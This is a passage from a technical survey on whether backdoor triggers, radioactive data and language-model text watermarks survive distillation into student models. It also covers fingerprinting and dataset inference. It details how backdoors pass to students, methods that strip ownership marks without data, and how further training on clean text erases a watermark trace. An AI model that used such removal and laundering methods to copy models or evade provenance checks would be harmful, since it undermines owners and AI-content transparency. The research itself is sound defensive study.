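| Grid in the corner | 71.9% / 96.9% | 74.6% / 4.3% |
| Trojan square, 3 × 3 | 80.9% / 96.8% | 72.9% / 1.7% |
| Trojan watermark | 82.7% / 93.9% | 77.5% / 11.1% |
| Blended picture | 77.0% / 74.4% | 78.0% / 4.3% |
| Trojan square, 8 × 8 | 80.5% / 57.2% | 72.6% / 17.8% |
| Square in the corner | 80.8% / 37.8% | 76.2% / 9.1% |
| Clean-label trigger | 76.8% / 17.5% | 69.4% / 2.1% |
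| Invisible, few pixels | 72.8% / 8.3% | 79.2% / 3.7% |
| Invisible, spread out | 82.0% / 0.3% | 77.2% / 1.2% |
| Wave pattern | 77.9% / 0% | 77.4% / 0% |

The "Trojan watermark" is an image pattern used in attacks, and "watermark" here does not refer to ownership. All the teachers had trigger accuracies of at least 94 percent. Three triggers transferred almost completely to the student through generated images, and none did through real photographs. Between three and eight of the ten triggers exceeded 90 percent, depending on which of the three data-free methods was used.

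The comparison isn't ideal because all these students were poor copies of their teachers. The teachers averaged 92.8 percent accuracy, while the students averaged 78.3 percent when trained on generated images and 75.5 percent when trained on real photographs. None of the twenty students meets the five-point rule of Lukas and colleagues.

A test on traffic signs avoids this problem. The teacher was 88.1 percent accurate. A student trained on generated images, without any real data, reached 87.0 percent and kept the backdoor, with a trigger accuracy of 99.5 percent. A student trained on real images reached 89.8 percent, and its trigger accuracy was 0.3 percent.

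It is hard to predict which triggers will transfer to the student. Hong, Zeng and colleagues suggest that triggers that are spread across the image transfer less easily than small local ones, but the Trojan watermark, which they also describe as distributed, reached 93.9 percent trigger accuracy in the student. Transfer also depends on the teacher. When they replaced the 16-layer teacher with a 40-layer one, the student's trigger accuracy for the grid fell from 96.9 to 4.6 percent, and its ordinary accuracy rose from 71.9 to 84.2 percent.

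### Why artificial queries can activate a trigger

The generator is trained to produce images on which teacher and student disagree, and a trigger causes such disagreement. Suppose the teacher assigns a picture of a cat probabilities of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "frog", while the student assigns 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence is 0.04. If the picture contains the trigger for "frog", the teacher's probabilities change to 0.01 and 0.99. A student that has not learned the trigger still assigns 0.8 and 0.2, so the divergence rises to 1.54. Making an image more like the trigger can therefore increase the divergence, even though the copier has never seen the trigger. The student then trains on the teacher's output for that image and begins to learn to classify images with the trigger as "frog".

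This argument shows that trigger-like images would score well, but doesn't prove that the generator will produce them. Hong, Zeng and colleagues looked for direct evidence by training a simple classifier to tell from the teacher's outputs whether an image contained the trigger. Its results on generated images were inconclusive, and the researchers left the question to later work.

Results were clearer for a method that uses no generator and cuts all its queries from one large picture. The teacher's outputs on these patches resembled its outputs on triggered inputs three to four times as often for the Trojan watermark, which passed to the student, as for an invisible trigger, which did not. The teacher does not influence how the patches are made, so the backdoor must reach the student through the teacher's answers. This may be because patches that fit no class well activate some of the same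 units as the trigger. The Trojan watermark also looks like noise, so parts of a patch may resemble it by chance.

Someone with the teacher's weights can also use information that the network stores about its training data. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which store the average and variance of each internal feature over the training set. Several data-free methods train the generator to produce images whose features match these statistics, because this makes the images more realistic. But if the owner mixed secret images into the training data, the stored statistics include those images too.

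*When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied teachers for which both effects are strong. These teachers are trained to make their outputs and internal features for a chosen group of images as different as possible from those for ordinary images. When the group consists of images with a trigger, matching the stored statistics pulls the generator towards a mixture of ordinary and triggered images, and the disagreement objective favours the triggered ones.

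With four triggers and three generator methods on CIFAR-10, the students' average trigger accuracy was at least 99.9 percent in eleven of the twelve combinations and 71.3 percent in the other. This is weaker evidence that marks survive than it seems, because four of the students had an ordinary accuracy of 10 percent and probably gave the target class for every image, with or without the trigger. The other eight were 18 to 44 points less accurate than their teachers.

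Another test in the same study is closer to an ownership mark. The teachers recognised house numbers and gave one fixed label to photographs from CIFAR-10. Two students trained with the DFQ method lost 4.3 and 3.5 points of accuracy, within the five-point limit, and gave the fixed label to at least 99.9 percent of the photographs. When Lukas and colleagues distilled teachers marked with unrelated images, using the original training images as queries, no student kept the mark.

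The two studies embedded their marks differently, so the queries may not fully explain the difference in their results. The 2025 test also didn't include students distilled from unmarked teachers, which would have shown how often the fixed label appears by chance.

An owner could use the effect defensively. In some tests by Hong, Chen and colleagues, copiers without real data got almost useless students from such teachers. A copier with real data would probably avoid this problem, since these teachers answer ordinary images normally.

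### Losing the mark or losing accuracy

Both teams developed methods to stop triggers from passing to the student. These methods identify suspicious artificial images by how the teacher responds to disturbances in the image or the network, and limit what the student learns from them. The 2023 method also tries to remove any trigger the student has already learned. The table shows its effect on CIFAR-10, with ordinary accuracy first and trigger accuracy second. CMI is a generator-based method with extra objectives that improve image quality.

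| Source of queries | Trigger | Unprotected student | Protected student |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMI | Trojan watermark | 89.1% / 99.0% | 79.8% / 8.0% |
| CMI | Square in the corner | 88.3% / 95.9% | 83.2% / 6.0% |
| Basic generator | Trojan watermark | 82.7% / 93.9% | 78.2% / 22.5% |
| Basic generator | Grid in the corner | 71.9% / 96.9% | 68.3% / 0.7% |
| Patches of one picture | Trojan watermark | 82.3% / 100% | 62.3% / 21.8% |
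| Patches of one picture | Grid in the corner | 79.8% / 99.6% | 78.2% / 14.5% |

The teacher had an accuracy of 93.8 percent. Only the first unprotected student came within five points of that, and that student kept 99 percent of the trigger's effect. Better images made the student more accurate but did not remove the backdoor. Protection removed most of the backdoor and brought the total accuracy loss to 14 points.

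The copier can sometimes avoid this trade-off on an easier task. With Hong, Chen and colleagues' protection, one student on the house-number task lost 4.2 points and gave the fixed label to none of the CIFAR-10 photographs. But every student protected this way on the CIFAR-10 task lost at least 12.9 points. Hong, Zeng and colleagues note that their method could remove ownership marks without training data, but they tested it only on attack triggers.

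Lu, Li and colleagues (2023) did test ownership marks in *Neural Dehydration*, which they describe as the first work to formally consider removing trigger-based marks without any data. Their method reconstructs images from the marked model, then fine-tunes that same model to forget the ones that seem related to the mark. It trains no new student, so the resulting model keeps the original architecture and most of the original information. The results therefore show how vulnerable marks are to someone with the weights, but not whether they survive distillation.

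Without any data, the method brought five marks on CIFAR-10, including the entangled mark, below the detection threshold and lowered accuracy by 3.3 to 5.5 points. Lu and colleagues allow a model to lose up to 10 percent of its original accuracy. Under the stricter five-point rule, the method would narrowly fail on one mark, which is based on a noise pattern.

The researchers rescaled the mark scores so that the threshold is always 50 percent, which makes low scores look high. Four of the five marks score between 40 and 48 percent, but if the original threshold was 10 percent, a model that matched no secret images would still score 44.

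All five marks assign one label to every secret image. The data-free version doesn't cover marks that give secret images separate labels, such as the abstract-image mark of Adi and colleagues. That mark also stayed above the threshold when the remover had 2,000 unlabelled photographs from another dataset, but fell below it with 1,000 labelled images from the original task, 2 percent of the training set. With those 1,000 images, the fine-tuned version of the entangled model was 93.3 percent accurate, while a new network that learned from the marked model's answers reached 48.8 percent.

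The reconstructed images also help explain when artificial queries reproduce a mark. Lu and colleagues argue that the network memorises the secret images because owners show them often during training, which leaves traces in the weights and the stored statistics. When they reconstructed images for one class at a time, some contained the white patches of the entangled mark or the coloured fringes of the abstract images. DeepInversion, an existing method designed to produce realistic images, made pictures that looked more like frogs, the ordinary members of the target class. Making the model forget those pictures barely affected the entangled mark. A copier who trains a student on realistic reconstructions may therefore encounter less of the mark than one who searches each class aggressively.

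Even the aggressive reconstructions were usually closer to ordinary images than to the owner's secret trigger images, but they contained enough of the mark to help remove it.

### Dataset marks after Knockoff copying

An owner can also mark the training data instead of teaching the model wrong answers. *On the Effectiveness of Dataset Watermarking in Adversarial Settings* (Tekgul and Asokan, 2022) tests "radioactive data", a method that slightly alters some training images but keeps their correct labels. The alterations shift the images' internal features in a secret direction, and a model trained on them becomes slightly more responsive to that direction. To test a suspect model through its outputs, the owner compares its classification loss on the original and altered images, and concludes that the mark is present if the loss is lower on the altered ones.

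The researchers trained teachers on five image datasets, with either 10 or 20 percent of the images marked. They copied each teacher into a student with the Knockoff method, using 100,000 unmarked ImageNet photographs. The table gives each student's loss of accuracy and its test score, where a positive score indicates that the student carries the mark.

| Training data | 10% marked: points lost / score | 20% marked: points lost / score |
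|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.4 / 0.160 | 5.6 / 0.240 |
| 10 classes of CIFAR-100 | 1.3 / 0.034 | −0.1 / 0.062 |
| 30 classes of CIFAR-100 | 1.1 / 0.002 | 1.4 / 0.071 |
| 50 classes of CIFAR-100 | 6.5 / −0.020 | 1.8 / 0.143 |
| CIFAR-100 | 6.9 / −0.033 | 6.9 / 0.198 |

The mark survived in eight of ten students. Tekgul and Asokan attribute both failures to poor copying and conclude that the mark survives when the student is accurate. But the CIFAR-100 student with 20 percent marked data lost just as much accuracy and still tested positive. The share of marked images may matter more, since all five students with 20 percent marked data tested positive. (The paper lists an accuracy loss of 4.7 points for one of the two failures, but the accuracies it reports differ by 6.5.)

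The mark's survival is consistent with the backdoor experiments, because a small shift in the features of normal training images can affect many of the teacher's ordinary answers. The student can learn the shift from the teacher's answers to unrelated photographs, and the copier has no wrong labels to filter out.

The owner can also align the student's internal features with those of a reference network, then look for the secret direction in the student's last layer. This test reads the mark from the weights, but unlike the scheme of Uchida and colleagues, it doesn't require the student to have the teacher's original weights. Using the marked images for the alignment, the researchers detected the mark in eight of the ten students at the 5 percent level. The test missed it in the two students for 10 classes of CIFAR-100, and had also missed it in their teachers.

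The test based on answers has no calculated false-positive rate. Its threshold of zero seems cautious, because the unmarked models that Tekgul and Asokan tested scored between −0.17 and −3.4. Even the two students that failed scored closer to zero than any of these. But none of the unmarked models was a Knockoff student, so the study doesn't show how copying with unrelated photographs affects the score when the teacher has no mark.

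## Marks carried by the text a model generates

Owners can mark text as well as training images. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a language model's choice of words, so training a student on the text also trains it on the pattern. Backdoors rarely survived sequence distillation because they hardly showed in ordinary answers, whereas a text watermark is present wherever the model had a real choice between words.

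### How a key settles the choice of words

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives an example. The words "grey" and "overcast" may be about equally suitable after "The weather today was cold and", and a language model normally uses a random number to choose between them. With a watermark, the choice depends on a secret key and the last few words instead.

In one common design, the key and the preceding tokens select part of the vocabulary, called the green list, and the model adds a constant $\delta$ to the score of every token on it. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) uses this design in most of its experiments. Suppose "grey" and "overcast" each have a probability of 50 percent and only "grey" is on the list. With $\delta = 2$, the probability of "grey" rises to 88 percent. After other words, the key selects a different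 list, which may include "overcast" instead, so neither word becomes much more common overall. Anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens. If each list holds a quarter of the vocabulary, about a quarter of the tokens in unmarked text should be green.

Another design, called Gumbel-max, determines the choice completely without changing any word's overall probability. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, built their watermark on it. The key and the preceding tokens give each candidate $v$ a number $R_v$ between 0 and 1, which looks random to anyone without the key. If $p_v$ is the model's probability for the candidate, the model picks the one with the largest value of

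$$R_v^{1/p_v}.$$

Suppose "grey" has a probability of 0.6 and gets the number 0.5, while "overcast" has a probability of 0.4 and gets 0.8. The values are 0.31 and 0.57, so the model writes "overcast". Across all possible keys, it still picks "grey" 60 percent of the time.

To test a text, the owner recomputes the number $R_t$ for each token and adds up $-\ln(1-R_t)$. In unmarked text each token contributes 1 on average. In marked text a token contributes 1.5 on average if the model was choosing between two equally likely candidates. A hundred such choices add up to about 150, which is five standard deviations above the 100 expected by chance. If only one word is possible, as after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the token carries no signal.

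With a single key, Gumbel-max always gives the same answer to the same prompt. TextSeal avoids this by switching at random between two keys, normally using the second for a tenth of the tokens. Human raters compared marked and unmarked answers to 6,000 questions in five languages. They preferred the marked answer 643 times and the unmarked one 620 times, and called the rest ties.

### Why a student of any design can learn the pattern

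If "overcast" follows "cold and" unusually often in the teacher's text, a student trained on that text learns to use the word there more often too. The student needs no access to the teacher's weights or probabilities, and its architecture matters only insofar as it affects how well the student learns from text. Logit distillation can also pass on the pattern. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), students trained to match a watermarked teacher's probabilities on ordinary human writing learned to generate watermarked text.

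A student model learns the watermark key's preferences only for contexts that occurred in its training data, because the preference after "cold and" gives no information about the one after "wet and". A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token contexts and 125 trillion three-token ones, and most of them never occur in a given training set. The longer the context, the less often the student sees it repeated, and the less often a tester finds one that the student has learned.

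Sander and colleagues measured the effect on a Llama 1 student they had fine-tuned entirely on marked text. Scoring 30,000 tokens of its output gave a typical p-value of about $10^{-44}$ when the key used one preceding token, $10^{-10}$ when it used two, and 0.04 when it used four. In the teacher's own text, the marks were about equally easy to find at all three lengths. Owners still have a reason to choose longer contexts, because short ones recur within an answer and the key then favours the same word each time.

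The same study extended the term radioactivity from marked images to language models and introduced the test that later work uses as a baseline. The test scores only contexts that also occur in marked text from the teacher. To keep repeated and copied text from skewing the result, it counts each combination of context and next token once and skips contexts that appear in the prompt. Without these two rules, the test gave models that had not been trained on marked text an average p-value below $10^{-30}$.

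In the main experiment, a Llama 2 teacher wrote 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, and the researchers fine-tuned a Llama 1 student on mixtures of marked and unmarked pairs. Marking 5 percent of the pairs was enough for a p-value below $10^{-5}$ if the owner could read the student's predictions for any text, even without knowing which texts the student had learned from. An owner who could only use the student's API needed about 10 percent.

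TextSeal shows that the trace also survives with three-token contexts in distillation of mathematical reasoning. The teacher was a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and the student was the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-3B. The teacher wrote solutions to 5,000 problems, and the researchers kept the correct, complete and non-repetitive solutions to problems the student could not already solve. Training raised the student's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 64.5 to 79.9 percent, compared with 75.5 percent for a student of an unmarked teacher.

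Sander and colleagues then fed the training solutions back into the student and scored its top prediction at each position. The p-value was about $10^{-84}$, or $10^{-110}$ when they gave more weight to positions where several words were plausible. Two other watermarks, including the SynthID-Text watermark that Google uses in Gemini, also passed to the student. These p-values are a best case for the owner, because the test requires both the student's predictions and its training text, and an owner who suspects a competitor's API may have neither.

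### Watermark Basins: comparing gradients instead of counting words

In *Watermark Basins* (October 2026), Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, from the same Meta group as TextSeal, presented a test that needs only the suspect model's answers. They began by studying a student model whose weights they could inspect. They fine-tuned one base model twice on the same problems, once with marked solutions and once with unmarked ones. The part of the weight change that the unmarked solutions could not account for gave them a "watermark direction". Moving the marked student's weights a short way along this direction erased the trace, but the trace survived much larger moves in the direction of ordinary task learning. They call the region in which the trace persists a watermark basin, and they mapped it for only one student and one key.

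A verifier with only API access cannot see these weights and must test for the same direction through a separate model, the probe. The test has three stages.

1. The verifier takes a small clean model, fine-tunes it briefly on unmarked answers from the teacher and then freezes it. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the gradient of $\log p(y \mid x)$ gives the change in the probe's weights that would make the answer more likely. The verifier averages these gradients over the suspect's answers to get $\Delta_{\text{sus}}$. It does the same with the teacher's answers to other prompts, once for the real key and once for each of 999 decoy keys that the owner has never used.

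2. All these gradients look alike at first, because every answer is about mathematics and has a similar format. To remove what they share, the verifier collects answers from 43 public models that never saw the watermark and finds the 100 directions in which their gradients vary most. If the columns of $U$ are these directions, the verifier keeps only the remainder,

$$\tilde\Delta = (I - UU^\top)\,\Delta.$$

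3. The score $S(k)$ of a key is the cosine similarity between the suspect's remainder and the one for that key. With $M$ decoys $k_1, \dots, k_M$ and the real key $k^*$, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{j : S(k_j) \ge S(k^*)\}}{M+1}.$$

A two-number example shows why the second stage matters. Suppose the suspect's gradient and the real key's gradient are both (10, 1), and a decoy's is (10, −1). The suspect's similarity is 1 to the real key and 0.98 to the decoy, so the two are hard to tell apart. If the first number is the shared part, removing it changes the similarities to 1 and −1.

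If four of the 999 decoys score at least as high as the real key, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. The smallest possible p-value is 0.001. The formula assumes that the real key and the decoys were drawn in the same way, so the real key is equally likely to take any place in the ranking if the suspect has learned nothing about it. Unlike the binomial test for triggers, the formula does not assume that the suspect's answers are independent.

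Chang and colleagues tested 24 student models from six families, with 135 million to 8.2 billion parameters. For each context length, they trained 50 students of each model, 1,200 in all, on 1,900 marked solutions from the DeepSeek teacher. They read about a million tokens from each student. The earlier test in the table is the 2024 test, applied to the same answers.

| Tokens of context | New test, 1% false positives | New test, 0.1% | Earlier test, 1% | Earlier test, 0.1% |
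|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 86% | 79% | 52% | 29% |
| Two | 78% | 66% | 29% | 12% |
| Three | 65% | 45% | 7% | 1.3% |

The trace did not depend on the student and teacher belonging to the same model family. The teacher and the probe were both Qwen models, but at the 0.1 percent level the new test still detected every Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct student with one-token contexts and 66 percent of those with three-token contexts. However, some of the 24 models are base and instruction-tuned versions of the same design. All 24 were already trained language models, so the experiment doesn't cover a student that starts from random weights.

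According to Chang and colleagues, the test mostly misses students that failed to learn the task, so a copier could escape detection only by giving up the ability they wanted to copy. The smallest students, based on SmolLM2-135M-Instruct, fit this explanation. They solved 1.5 percent of GSM8K problems after training, and the test detected 7 percent of them with one-token contexts. Other results don't fit. Students based on Qwen3-8B-Base solved 87 percent of the problems in the three-token experiment, but the test detected only 24 percent of them. The earlier test also did much better on one weak model, Gemma-2-2B, detecting 88 percent of students compared with 7 percent for the new test.

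The new method also works with other watermarks, since it needs only text written under each key. With SynthID-Text, it found all 50 students at the 0.1 percent level for one-token contexts and 78 percent for three-token contexts, while the earlier test found 8 percent and 4 percent, respectively. Preparing the 1,000 keys takes about 450 hours on one graphics processor, and testing each suspect model after that takes less than two hours.

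### False alarms for a single key

The ranking formula guarantees the false-positive rate only on average over randomly drawn keys, but an owner tests many suspect models with the same key. If that key matches patterns common in text from unrelated models, it will produce more false positives than the formula predicts.

Chang and colleagues checked this by treating each of the 1,000 keys in turn as the real one and testing it on the 43 public models at three sampling temperatures. At a nominal false-positive rate of 5 percent, the median key flagged 4.3 percent of these 129 cases. One key in ten flagged about 10 percent or more, and the worst flagged between 23 and 26 percent, depending on the context length. With a perfectly calibrated test, the worst of 1,000 keys should rarely exceed 13.5 percent. An owner should therefore check the chosen key on innocent models first, as with a fixed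 set of trigger images. But 129 cases are far too few to confirm a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent for one key.

As a control, the researchers trained 50 students on unmarked solutions from the same teacher and tested each student with a different key. The test flagged none of them, even at the 5 percent level, so it seems to respond to the watermark rather than to the teacher's general style.

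### When the trace becomes unreadable

The verifier has to guess which ability the copier wanted. Chang and colleagues trained 100 student models on one collection of maths problems, OpenR1-Math, and tested them on several subjects. With one-token contexts and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, they detected all the students when testing on other problems from the same collection, 74 percent on a second maths collection and 14 percent on GSM8K. They detected 5 percent on programming tasks and 1 percent on general conversation. A negative result on one subject is therefore weak evidence that nobody copied the model for another.

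Detection also depends on the share of marked text in the student's training data. With three-token contexts and the same false-positive rate, the test did no better than chance when at most 10 percent of the solutions carried the mark, but it detected more than 90 percent of students once the share reached 75 percent. A student that learned from several teachers, or mostly from human writing, could therefore have seen too little marked text to be detected. Detection also rose with the number of trainable weights, from 16 percent of students when the researchers trained a small set of added weights to 100 percent when they trained a much larger set.

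Further training on clean text weakened the trace most. After the students trained on unmarked reasoning about programming and science, the test flagged 3 to 6 percent of them at the 5 percent level, which is what chance would give. Their average accuracy on two maths tests fell by at most 3.6 points, so this removal method would meet the five-point rule of Lukas and colleagues. After training on maths questions in several languages, 21 to 33 percent remained detectable. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and changed the weights far less, left every student detectable at the 5 percent level. Mild compression left at least 99 percent detectable.

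According to the paper's summary, the trace survives in the weights after training on clean text. The evidence is a test of the student's predictions on the copier's own training solutions. It still flagged at least 92 percent of students at the 5 percent level, but when the researchers ran it on new problems, detection fell by 41 to 87 points. They acknowledge in the appendix that the high figure shows the students still have those solutions memorized, not that the watermark survives. An owner would normally have no access to the copier's training solutions.

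*Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that a student model can acquire its teacher's abilities without inheriting the watermark.

### A text watermark stored in the weights

The watermarks described so far act outside the model's weights, when the model picks each word, so they protect only text that the owner's software generates. In *WoE Wrote It?* (August 2026), te Lintelo, Wu and Picek moved the pattern into the weights. Their method applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

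The owner secretly picks three experts, each in a different layer in the second half of the network, and draws a secret green list containing a quarter of the vocabulary. The owner then trains only these experts to make green tokens more likely. The list is the same for every context, but the bias acts only where the router selects at least one of the three experts. In OLMoE, one of eight models in the study, the router did so at about 37 percent of positions.

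To test a text, the owner runs it through the marked model and notes the positions at which the secret experts would have acted. If $H$ is the number of green tokens that follow these positions, and $\mu_t$ the probability that the unmarked model would have written a green token at position $t$, the score is

$$Z = \frac{H - \sum_t \mu_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t \mu_t(1-\mu_t)}}.$$

With 100 such positions and $\mu_t = 0.25$ throughout, an innocent text should contain 25 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 4.3. A text with 40 would score 3.5. te Lintelo and colleagues set the threshold using four kinds of innocent text: human writing, and text from the unmarked model, from a harmlessly fine-tuned version of it, and from a model in another family. At a false-positive rate of about 1 percent, they detected 92.5 percent of 300-token marked texts, averaged over the eight models. The mark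 lowered accuracy on five benchmarks by an average of 0.4 points but made the text 14 percent less predictable to another language model, which suggests that it affects word choice more than the ability to solve tasks.

For the distillation test, two marked teacher models each generated 40,000 passages of 512 tokens. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on these passages. It is a dense model, which means it has no experts and uses all its weights for every token.

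| Teacher | Student's texts flagged | Texts flagged from student of unmarked teacher |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 79.2% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 81.1% | 1.3% |

The text therefore carried the signal into a network that lacks the part where the owner had placed it. Te Lintelo and colleagues explain that the student must have learned to prefer green tokens in the contexts that activate the secret experts. The fixed list of green tokens probably helped, because a student can learn one constant preference for certain words more easily than a different preference for every context.

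These percentages refer to single texts, whereas those in *Watermark Basins* refer to whole students, so the two 79 percent figures are not comparable. An owner who collected 100 texts from one of these students could expect about 80 to exceed the threshold, compared with one or two from a control student. The students were 2.4 and 3.1 points less accurate than their teachers, which makes them usable copies by the five-point rule. But Llama-3-8B-Instruct was already capable before training on the teachers' text, so its accuracy does not show how much it learned from them.

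### Watermarks in Claude's text

Text watermarks are now in wide use. Anthropic has marked text from new Claude models since August 2026, using a version of SynthID-Text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported that the company did so to comply with European Union transparency rules, and Anthropic gives the same reason. It signed the EU's code of practice on AI-generated content in July 2026, along with about 190 others, and applies the marks worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit them to one region.

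According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, text from supported models carries marks when it comes through the company's own API or through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, which are the channels a copier would use. By early December 2026 the company had extended the marks to many models released before August. Only groups such as regulators, journalists and researchers, and some businesses that have to check their own output, can use the detector.

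Anthropic presents the watermark as a way to estimate whether Claude helped to write a text, and doesn't claim in either document that it can be used against distillation. The SynthID-Text results of Chang and colleagues suggest that Claude's watermark could leave a trace in student models, but their teachers were open models, and nobody has published such a test for Claude. Anthropic says the key works with "a few words that come before" but doesn't say how many, and detection fell considerably as the context grew from one token to three. Anthropic also says that code generally carries less of the watermark than other text because it often has to be exact, so the trace would be weakest in students trained mainly to program.

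Even a clear detection would show only that a student learned from marked text. A developer can collect such text from public websites without using the API, and Sander and colleagues mention crowdworkers who used ChatGPT for tasks they were supposed to do themselves. A test based only on the student's answers would probably miss small amounts of marked text. With access to the student's predictions, however, 5 percent was enough for detection in the 2024 experiment. An owner would therefore need other evidence to show that the copying was deliberate.

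## Tests for distilled copies of unmarked models

An owner who never marked a model, or whose mark did not survive distillation, can still look for a fingerprint, a natural feature of the model's behaviour that its copies share and independent models lack. The false-positive rate is harder to determine for a fingerprint than for a watermark. A test for watermarked text, such as the one by Chang and colleagues, can compare the owner's secret key with decoy keys. A fingerprint has no key, so the owner has to test independent models to see how often they match.

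Xu and Robey (2026) use the word "fingerprinting" differently in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*. Their method changes which tokens the teacher samples to make its students easier to recognise, so it counts as a mark in the sense used here.

### What is left to compare

Comparing weights fails on a student that starts from fresh random weights, for the same reason that weight-based marks do. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (Huang, Tong and Chen, 2026) found that students that start from another pretrained model are no easier to match, in tests on models that answer questions about images. It reports AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen copy scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated model, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. HuRef, an existing method that compares weights, reached 0.98 on copies that had been fine-tuned, pruned, merged or compressed, but only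 0.49 on 64 distilled students. Methods that compare internal activations or gradients did no better on the students.

These students began as existing small models, so their weights still resembled those models and gave no information about the teacher. A test can therefore use only the student's behaviour: where its answers change, which mistakes it makes, how it writes and how much probability it assigns to another model's text.

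### Dataset inference

A classifier's decision boundary is the set of points where its answer changes. Training tends to push this boundary away from the training examples. Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021) reasoned in *Dataset Inference* that a student indirectly learns from its teacher's training data, so its boundary should also lie unusually far from those examples. The owner therefore needs training data that nobody else has.

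They illustrate the idea with a linear classifier $f$ for two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Part of each input indicates the class, and the other $D$ numbers are random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. After one pass through the training data, the weights for the noise are the sum of the noise in all the examples, each multiplied by its label. For a training example, this sum includes the example's own noise, which raises its margin $y f(x)$. On average,

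$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[y f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[y f(x)] = D\sigma^2.$$

The difference is small compared with the variation between examples. With 50,000 training examples and $D = 900$, someone judging from a single example whether it was in the training set would be right 52.6 percent of the time. Averaging over the whole training set makes the answer almost certain.

For deep networks, the test works as follows:

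1. The owner takes private training images and public images of the same kind. Starting from each image, the owner adds random noise in one direction, step by step, until the owner's model changes its answer, and records the distance. Repeating this in 30 directions gives 30 distances per image.
2. The owner trains a small network to tell private from public images by these distances.
3. The owner measures the same distances in the suspect model, for example with ten private and ten public images, and scores them with the small network.
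4. A t-test compares the two groups of scores. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the suspect model treated both groups alike. A low p-value counts as evidence of copying, and a high one is inconclusive.

The owner needs only the suspect model's top labels, but testing 100 images can take almost 30,000 queries, and these reveal private images to whoever runs the model. Another version of the test uses the suspect model's weights to search for the nearest point in each of the other classes, but it usually gave weaker evidence.

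The table shows the original p-values with ten private images. The owner's model was a large Wide ResNet, and most suspects were smaller networks of the same type.

| Suspect model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's own model | $10^{-42}$ | $10^{-44}$ |
| Fine-tuned copy | $10^{-27}$ | $10^{-10}$ |
| Different architecture, trained on the private data | $10^{-10}$ | $10^{-14}$ |
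| Student distilled on the private data | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-5}$ |
| Student trained on probabilities for other images | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-1}$ |
| Student trained on top labels for other images | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-1}$ |
| Student from data-free distillation | $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-2}$ |
| Independent model | 0.68 | 1 |

The evidence was weakest for students whose makers did not have the owner's data, which is the usual situation in laundering. The CIFAR-100 student trained on probabilities reached the 1 percent level when the test used about 40 private images instead of ten. The model in the different-architecture row learned directly from the private data, so its result does not show that the test works for cross-architecture distillation.

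### The missing control

Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, found a flaw in the last row. The independent model had trained on the same public images used as the comparison group, so its boundary would tend to lie further from those images than from the private ones, the opposite of what the test looks for in a copy.

They replaced it with a fairer control by splitting the CIFAR-10 training set at random into two halves of 25,000 images. They trained the owner's model on one half and an independent model on the other, and kept the CIFAR-10 test images as the public comparison group. They did the same with CIFAR-100. The table gives each model's accuracy and its p-value with ten private images, averaged over five runs.

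| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's model | 87% / $10^{-18}$ | 65% / $10^{-30}$ |
| Independent model, other half of the data | 87% / $10^{-8}$ | 66% / $10^{-2}$ |
| Original type of control | 64% / 0.46 | 51% / 0.67 |

The test found stronger evidence of copying in the independently trained CIFAR-10 model than in the distilled students in the original study. Revealing more private images strengthened this false positive. Szyller and colleagues trained the small scoring network on more data, including some of the independent developer's, and then tried a larger network, but the p-values were still about $10^{-11}$ and $10^{-7}$.

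They also criticise the theory. The original guarantee averages over the whole training set, but an owner reveals only a few examples. If the owner reveals $k$ of $m$ examples, the probability of wrongly accusing an independent linear model is

$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{kD}}{2\sqrt{2m}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $m = 50{,}000$ and $D = 10$, this is 31 percent for 10,000 revealed examples and 49 percent for ten. A larger $D$ would help, but Szyller and colleagues show that when the class signal is weak, too much noise ruins the classifier. In their example, accuracy is at most 62 percent with $D = 1{,}000$.

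They explain the false accusations by the similarity of models trained on similar data, but this may not be the whole explanation. The independent model was trained on neither the owner's images nor the public ones, so it should have given similar results on both if the two groups were interchangeable. The low p-values suggest that the groups differed in some way unrelated to training, which the study did not isolate. An owner who randomly set aside part of the private data before training would have a better comparison group.

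Szyller and colleagues still call Maini and colleagues' method promising, but they would restrict it to owners whose data come from a clearly unique source. They doubt that anyone can eliminate false positives in other cases, such as when two companies buy different datasets that one vendor generated in the same way.

Copies can also escape detection. Training a model on deliberately perturbed images is a standard way to make it more robust, but it raised the p-value to 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and 0.43 on CIFAR-100 for a model that had learned from the owner's private data. The model lost 6 and 13 points of accuracy respectively, more than the five-point rule allows. Honest developers also use this kind of training. Szyller and Asokan found that ownership checks can conflict with robustness and privacy measures (*Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*,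 2022).

In a dispute, a low p-value would show that the suspect model responds differently to the owner's training images than to the comparison images. To support an accusation, the owner would also have to show that independent models trained on similar data do not do the same. Even then, the result would not distinguish copying the model from using its training data.

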